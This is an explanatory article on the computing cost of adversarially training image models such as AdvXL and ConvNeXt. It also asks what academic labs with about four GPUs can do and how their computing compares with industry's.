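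| *Double Visual Defense*, 2025 | CLIP, web images | UC Santa Cruz, Lawrence Livermore | TPU v4-512 pod | About a week |
| Pan and Yao, 2026 | ResNet-18s, three small datasets | Universities in Shenzhen and Hong Kong | GPU model not named | About 344 GPU-hours for 186 runs |

The last total is calculated from the training times that Pan and Yao list, multiplied by three runs per method. The other entries are reported figures, but they are hard to compare because some cover one run and others a whole study. Incomplete reporting is common in related fields too. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that 49% of the 2025 language-processing papers it examined gave both the model and the number of GPUs, up from about 15% in 2020.

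In 2020, Salman and colleagues released robust ImageNet models, including a ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues list it as trained for 100 epochs with three attack steps, which makes 400 passes over the data. In Wong and colleagues' mixed-precision test, four RTX 2080 Tis took about 25 minutes per pass with the same network. At that speed, training Salman's model would take about a week on four desktop GPUs.

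### How AdvXL made large models affordable

AdvXL mainly trains vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into square patches and process them together. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 image has 196 patches and a 112×112 image has 49, so the smaller image needs about a quarter of the computation.

Training has two stages:

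1. A long first stage uses small images and a weak attack, by default 112 pixels and one attack step.
2. A short second stage uses 224-pixel images and three attack steps.

Wang and colleagues tested several ways to shrink the first stage, using a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Every model in the table also went through the second stage.

| First-stage images | Relative computation | Unaltered images | PGD-20 |
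|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.00 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.50 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 pixels, random 75% of patches removed | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the whole image worked better than removing patches, probably because it keeps more of the image's overall content. Strengthening the first-stage attack from one step to three doubled the computation without improving accuracy under PGD-20, which stayed at 52.5%. The second stage was essential, because without it the model trained at 112 pixels reached only 39.3%.

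Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses the text encoder from a released CLIP-type model to turn each caption into a vector. The text encoder stays frozen while the image network learns to match each attacked image with its own caption rather than with the others in the batch.

The largest model, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion weights, was trained on DataComp-1B, a dataset of about 1.3 billion captioned images. It processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels with two attack steps, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 pixels with three steps. More than 99% of the samples were at the smallest size. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.4 points above the previous best, and training it took about 15 times the computation.

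Wang and colleagues estimate that training on all 5.12 billion samples at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation as AdvXL. Counting patches and passes gives roughly that factor if every image is 336 pixels wide, but only eight to nine at the more usual 224 pixels.

Much of the gain in robustness came from data. A ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet reached 55.0% accuracy under PGD-20, and a larger ViT-H/14 did no better. Adding ImageNet-21K, a dataset about ten times as large, raised the ViT-L/16 to 56.1% with the same number of training samples and to 58.3% with a longer schedule. With 400 million web images and a still longer schedule, it reached 62.2%. Training on this much data was possible because the first stage took little compute.

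The training was affordable only with outside support, however, from Google's TPU Research Cloud and Cloud Research Credits programmes and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. Wang and colleagues give no device count, but they say training at this scale takes on the order of thousands of TPU- or GPU-days. Even 1,000 GPU-days would occupy four GPUs for about eight months.

### An expensive record on small images

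CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, but Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their record-setting network. It learned from 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from generative models. Each update used a ten-step attack and took about nine times as much arithmetic as an ordinary update.

AdvXL's published totals appear to count only forward passes. If we add the backward passes and count operations as Bartoldson and colleagues do, its largest run took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations. If the CIFAR-10 record run was close to the stated minimum, it took at least a third as much computation as training a billion-weight model on web images. The CIFAR-10 figure also leaves out the computation used to generate the synthetic images.

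Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs to work out how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of the data. They concluded that an earlier record model, with 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million weights trained on more data reached 71.59%. A smaller network also needs less memory, which helps labs with modest GPUs.

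Much larger budgets would bring limited gains. The fitted curves level off near 90% accuracy, about what three members of the research team would have achieved on the attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs, which is more than companies or universities can manage.

Pan and Yao give another reason to be cautious about such records, citing evidence that very large synthetic datasets can resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. Their benchmark allows no extra data, so a lab with a few GPUs can compare training methods on equal terms.

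### Where the savings came from

Reported speedups often combine the effects of faster chips, better use of those chips, weaker attacks and work that other groups have already done. These effects need to be separated because a lab can adopt better software immediately but can't count on donated computing.

Faster chips don't explain the speedups of 2020. When Wong and colleagues reran older code on their own GPUs, it took slightly longer than earlier papers had reported, for example 83 hours instead of 80 for PGD training on CIFAR-10. Newer chips helped more in later years. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short timing tests that ordinary training of a ViT with 325 million weights would take 45 days on four RTX 3090s, much cheaper desktop cards, 14 days on four A100s, and 7 days on four H100s, the generation after the A100.

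**Better use of the same chips** can cut training time about as much as moving to chips one or two generations newer. Khandelwal and colleagues compiled models into faster GPU code, swapped some layers for hand-optimised versions, turned on TF32 arithmetic and searched for the best combination of memory-saving methods. Together, these changes made training Pythia language models 4.3 times as fast on average, with the same batch size and number of updates. Some memory-saving methods slow down each operation, but they can shorten training by letting each GPU process more examples at once.

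Those tests covered only ordinary training. Attack passes run through the same layers, so they should also speed up, though not necessarily by the same factor of 4.3. In tests on small models, packing several minibatches into one attack made PGD-10 training 3.4 times as fast on four GPUs.

Weaker attacks save more, but partly because the goal is easier. Xie and colleagues' 2018 run made 31 passes per image for 110 epochs, or 3,410 in total. Singh and colleagues' shorter runs made three passes per image for 50 epochs, or 150 in total, which is about 23 times fewer. The perturbation limit also fell from 16/255 to 4/255. With a smaller limit, the attack may need fewer steps, but the model learns to resist only smaller changes. One of Singh and colleagues' best models scored 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255.

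Extra attack steps gained little at a fixed limit of 4/255. A small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reached 46.4% with one step and 47.5% with two. Training for 300 epochs with three steps raised this to 50.2% but took eight times as many passes as the two-step run.

Labs saved computation by starting from released models, and the totals rarely include that computation. Singh and colleagues began adversarial training with ordinary classifiers that others had published. This raised one ViT from 34.4% to 44.3% and a ConvNeXt from 37.1% to 41.6%, compared with starting from random weights and training for the same 50 epochs. It also let them use heavy data augmentation, which crops, mixes and erases parts of training images. Augmentation raised the ConvNeXt further, to 46.5%, but an attempt to train with it from random weights failed.

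Singh and colleagues compare this 46.5%, reached after 150 passes per image, with the 44.4% an earlier ConvNeXt reached after 220. But the count of 150 leaves out the ordinary training behind the published weights. For versions with a redesigned first block, they had to do some of that training themselves. The small ConvNeXt needed another 100 epochs, which brings its total to 250 passes. The released weights still saved them work, but the full training took more computation than the comparison shows.

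Robust models are also useful starting points. Singh and colleagues took models trained at 4/255 and fine-tuned them at 8/255 for 25 epochs. Their best reached 33.2%, while the best earlier model in their comparison, which was trained at 8/255 from the start, reached 28.7%. They released their models and used them to train robust networks for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. A lab that starts from such a model avoids repeating most of the original training.

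### What four GPUs can do

Four GPUs running for five days provide 480 GPU-hours. The table shows how long several projects would take on four GPUs of the kind each project used. The figures for Bartoldson and colleagues are estimates that assume A100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Project | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| MixAT on a language model with 7 billion weights | 8 | 2 hours |
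| Wong and colleagues, one ImageNet model | 49 | 12 hours |
| Pan and Yao, 186 runs on small images | 344 | 3.6 days |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best model | Over 2,200 | Over 3 weeks |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 6,700 | 10 weeks |
| Singh and colleagues, whole study | 20,000 | 30 weeks |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, all runs | Over 22,000 | Over 33 weeks |

Labs working at this scale now routinely run small benchmarks, repeat runs with different seeds, and do ablations, which remove or change one part of a method at a time. Pan and Yao used 344 GPU-hours to run 21 methods on two datasets and 20 on a third, with three seeds each. In that time, the original code of Mądry and colleagues would complete about four CIFAR-10 runs on an RTX 2080 Ti. Labs also easily have enough compute to fine-tune a language model against jailbreaks, if someone else has already trained the model.

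A lab could also run the missing experiment that separates the effect of batch size from that of the number of updates. On CIFAR-10, comparing two batch sizes that differ sixfold would take four runs of about 17, 100, 100 and 600 epochs. At the speed of Pan and Yao's PGD training, the four runs would take about 16 GPU-hours in total, so repeating them with three seeds would take about two days on one GPU. Tuning the learning rate for each run would multiply that time, but the experiment would still be feasible.

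The ImageNet version is much harder. Its four runs total 245 epochs, which would take about 2,500 GPU-hours per seed at the speed Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured for four-step PGD on six GPUs. Running three seeds on four of those GPUs would take about 11 weeks, not counting any tuning.

Large models pose the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues tested design choices mostly on small networks and write that a similar study on their large ConvNeXt was not feasible. They also left out other network types because they lacked the computing power. By a simple count of passes, adding a three-step attack would increase the training time of the 325-million-weight ViT on four A100s from 14 days to eight weeks. A lab might manage one such run, but not a series of ablations. Scaling studies and training on web-scale data still need a cluster.

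Even renting a cluster is unrealistic for most academics. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Forty-one percent had no support for jobs across several machines in their institution's cluster, so many labs could not use the multi-machine methods even if their university owned enough GPUs. One respondent reported sometimes waiting two to three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines.

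Methods that run on a single machine suit this hardware better. Four GPUs per machine is also becoming common in Australia, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

### The gap with industry

The records from Santa Cruz, Tübingen and Livermore suggest that public institutions can compete in adversarial training for images. They are weak evidence that efficiency narrowed the wider gap with companies, because companies can use the same public methods and may have put less effort into these benchmarks.

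Industry still has far more computing power than universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, identified none from academia. The computation used to train notable models was doubling about every five months. At that rate, a 4.3-fold speedup offsets less than a year of growth, and only if companies don't adopt it too.

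*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that language-processing papers with industry authors had higher median GPU capacity and appeared more often among the papers with the most capacity. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that industry dominated the high end of computing power and that institutions with more computing power tended to publish more-cited work. The number of GPUs alone was only modestly linked to citations, which makes sense because four H100s are much faster than four desktop cards.

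Access is also unequal among researchers. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the respondents who answered the question had fewer than eight GPUs, while 6.6% had access to 85.6% of the total. Shared national computing has not removed the imbalance in the United States. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category, used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), even the top universities are considerably less well equipped than national laboratories and industry.

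An earlier survey suggests that computing may not be the main limit on academic research. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 400 US AI researchers about their projects for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, more respondents named talent than computing as a limit on the projects they chose, and lack of data was a more common reason to reject a project than lack of computing. Academics spent less on computing than industry researchers but reported similar concerns.

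Both sets of findings can be true, because researchers tend to choose questions that suit their equipment. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 70–80% of their respondents used GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running trained models and training small ones, while only 17% pre-trained models, all with fewer than a billion weights. Most wanted to run more expensive experiments. The sample was small and came partly from social media, so it may over-represent frustrated researchers. But a survey about current projects can also miss experiments that researchers never considered because they lacked the hardware.
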